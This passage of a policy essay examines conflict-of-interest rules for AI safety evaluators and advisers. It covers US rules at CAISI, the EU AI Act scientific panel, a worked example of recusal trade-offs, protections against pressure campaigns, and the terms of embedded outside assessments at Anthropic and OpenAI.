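CAISI's federal employees are subject to the general US rules on financial conflicts of interest and the appearance of conflicts, which give staff fewer grounds for a waiver than they give committee members.

The European Union has rules specifically for AI advisers. Its scientific panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. The panel can also alert the office to serious risks. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026), the European Commission announced that it had appointed 60 experts.

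*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant facts about close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The regulation does not automatically ban members from owning shares, and it sets no waiting period, so an engineer could join the panel immediately after leaving an AI developer.

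An earlier draft would have required members to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from model providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The change was sensible because almost every AI expert has some interest in the subject, and a campaign could have used a trivial one to get a member removed.

The panel's size makes recusal easy. It has 60 members, and the Commission can staff each task with only three, a rapporteur who leads the work and two contributors. Members can also draft an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel has to support it, which gives a company less reason to target any one critic. But members earn fees only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they do their most independent work unpaid.

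### An example with five developers

Suppose a public body tests models from five developers, A to E. Each submits five models a year, so there are 50 reviews over a two-year term. An engineer from A applies to be a tester. She has sold her vested shares but will lose $3 million of unvested stock if she leaves, unless A agrees to let it keep vesting.

| Rule | Reviews she can fully join | Unvested stock |
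|---|---|---|
| She keeps the stock, and the body counts every review as affecting its value | 0 | Keeps |
| She keeps the stock and stays out of A's reviews | 40 | Keeps |
| She keeps the stock and informs A's reviews without voting | 40, plus 10 as an informant | Keeps |
| She gets a waiver for everything | 50 | Keeps |
| She gives up the stock and waits a year before starting | 25 | Loses |
| She gives up the stock and stays out of A's reviews for a year | 45 | Loses |
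| She gives up the stock, with no other limit | 50 | Loses |

If she worked at CAISI, the first row would probably apply for as long as she kept the stock, because a damaging report on B could send customers to A. She would be unlikely to get a waiver because $3 million is a substantial sum. An agreement with A to keep her stock vesting would probably count as a contract that could affect her independence, which would bar her from the EU panel. Once she had given up the stock, the EU regulation would let her join any review, though the Commission could consider her old job when assigning the work.

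If she is recused for a year after giving up the stock, the body loses her for only five reviews, but they are the ones where her knowledge of A is freshest. She could still brief the reviewers on how A builds its models. Giving up $3 million is the larger difficulty. The body could hardly compensate her, since that is almost a third of CAISI's annual budget. A could instead pay her a fixed sum when she leaves, which would not depend on how A performs afterward. A's competitors could fairly object that it had paid someone who was about to become a tester, so she should then stay out of A's reviews for the full two years.

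Suppose the body has 20 testers, ten of whom used to work for A, and puts four on each review. Its 25 reviews a year create 100 places, or five per tester. If A's former employees stay out of A's five reviews, the ten testers who never worked there must fill all 20 places on them. They can then fill only 30 of the 80 places on other developers' reviews. A's former employees fill the other 50, so they hold more than 60 percent of the places on reviews of A's rivals.

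The average workload remains manageable until A's former employees make up 80 percent of the staff, but the body will run short of eligible testers before then. If A submits three models at once, the reviews need 12 testers and only ten are eligible. If three testers specialise in biological risks and two of them came from A, one person has to do all the biology tests on A's models.

A time limit on recusal solves most of this problem. If testers stay for four years and arrive at a steady rate, a one-year recusal affects only two or three of the ten at any time. But if all ten kept their A stock and the law barred them from every review, the other ten could complete only 12 of the year's 25 reviews.

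A rival such as B might also demand that the ten former employees of A stay out of its reviews. If the other developers did the same, the ten would have almost nothing to do. The body should decide before the first complaint that a past job with a competitor is not disqualifying on its own. It should also put at least one tester without ties to A on every team, and it has enough people to do so even when all ten are staying out of A's reviews.

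### Protecting advisers from campaigns

Nobody seems to have tested the usual protections in a controlled study, so the evidence comes mostly from past cases.

The cases best support publishing a written ethics decision on the day of the appointment. It should list the adviser's ties, state which matters she will stay out of and for how long, and explain why. If NHTSA had published one for Mary Cummings, it could have addressed her Veoneer shares before her opponents raised them, and the reason she stayed out of Tesla matters would be public. Published declarations also let researchers check Kennedy's claims about the vaccine committee, though its members were still removed.

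The EU publishes its panel members' declarations of interests, but the regulation does not require the Commission to explain publicly why it accepted a declared interest. A short published explanation would make it harder for a campaign to present the interest as something it had uncovered.

Applying one standard to critics and supporters is harder. The EU's ban covers ties to AI providers but not to groups that campaign against them, although members must declare ties to those groups if the ties could appear to compromise their independence. There is a good reason for the difference, since a provider can gain directly from lenient advice. But opponents will call it a double standard, as CREW did with the FDA's tobacco panel. Officials can check their decisions by imagining each case with the tie reversed. If they would allow an adviser to have a grant from a donor who wants strict AI rules,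 they should be able to explain why they would not allow a similar grant from a donor who opposes such rules. The FDA's treatment of Curt Furberg and his colleagues on the 2005 painkiller panel shows how much damage an inconsistent standard can do, but no case shows that a consistent one stops campaigns against advisers.

Fixed terms offer little protection if an official can end them at will, as the dismissal of the 17 vaccine advisers showed. The EU panel's members have stronger formal protection. The regulation provides for dismissal if they resign, break the confidentiality rules, or no longer meet the conditions on independence, impartiality and objectivity. Similar limits on dismissing members of US committees would require a statute or a presidential directive.

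The EU's protection for panel members has weak points. A campaign could argue that a critic is no longer impartial, so the Commission should say in advance that publishing a technical opinion does not by itself show bias. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified experts, which lets the panel keep working after a dismissal but also makes it easier to dismiss someone. And because terms last only two years, the Commission can remove a troublesome member by not renewing their term. A single longer term would remove that threat, but it would also keep weaker members on the panel for longer. The panel is only six months old, and no known campaign has tested these rules.

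Legal and security help should be ready before an adviser needs it. Cummings had to hire her own security, whereas Argentina's central bank advanced its staff their legal defence costs. The evidence that support keeps people in their jobs is thin and comes mainly from interviews, such as those with tobacco researchers. But the help costs little compared with losing a specialist, and threats can deter good candidates even when they don't change anyone's advice.

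An agency can also try to keep lobbyists away from individual advisers. In its *List of Participants* (2018) for a meeting on its procedures, the cancer agency IARC asked outsiders to send their material to the agency instead, and warned that it would "publicly reveal any attempt to influence the meeting". Such a warning is more likely to deter a company with a reputation to protect than an anonymous stranger.

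An industry can also put pressure on the agency itself. Peter Infante's *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* describes a campaign that enlisted members of Congress and tried to undermine the cancer agency's funding. Infante thinks the campaign is intimidating to panel members. He was not a neutral observer, because he had lost his place on the EPA's glyphosate panel after an industry complaint. But if he is right about the funding, a ban on contacting advisers would not have helped.

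### Assessors inside companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. This eases the recruitment problem, because evaluators can learn how a leading developer works without joining it. But it also gives the company a good deal of control over the people evaluating it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

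The first major test came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The right to describe redactions was useful because it let readers know that a lot was missing, but they still cannot check the conclusions themselves.

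Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked about the redactions in METR's report. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company's concern about competitors is plausible, but it better justifies keeping the evidence from the public than refusing to show it to anyone in confidence. In the EU, a panel member working on a task can ask for information from a developer if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office, rather than the developer, then decides whether the request is justified.

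OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, and in November the company announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access would not be comparable to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

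OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It has good reason to check that visitors will keep its secrets. But a company should not decide whether its own assessor is biased, because it could exclude a critic on the same ground that Eli Lilly raised against Sanjay Kaul. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. Transluce calls the committee independent, but according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Someone with no seat on either board would be a better judge.

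It also matters whether employees can talk freely to assessors. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that assessors need such conversations to find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But OpenAI would then learn the identity of an employee with a serious worry before she could explain it to Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

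Assessors can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. A possible buyer is much like a prospective employer, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as independent oversight.

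METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. The disclosure is to METR's credit, and in such a small field a ban on friendships would leave few evaluators. The power to end access is a more serious problem. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their report. Bak-Coleman also worries that evaluators will soften their findings to get invited back.

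Companies could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing assessors access for a fixed period and letting them finish and publish their report even if the relationship breaks down. A law could go further by requiring developers to admit assessors chosen and paid by a regulator. A company that thought an assessor had a conflict of interest would then have to give its evidence to the regulator, which would decide whether the assessor should sell any shares involved, stay out of one review or leave.
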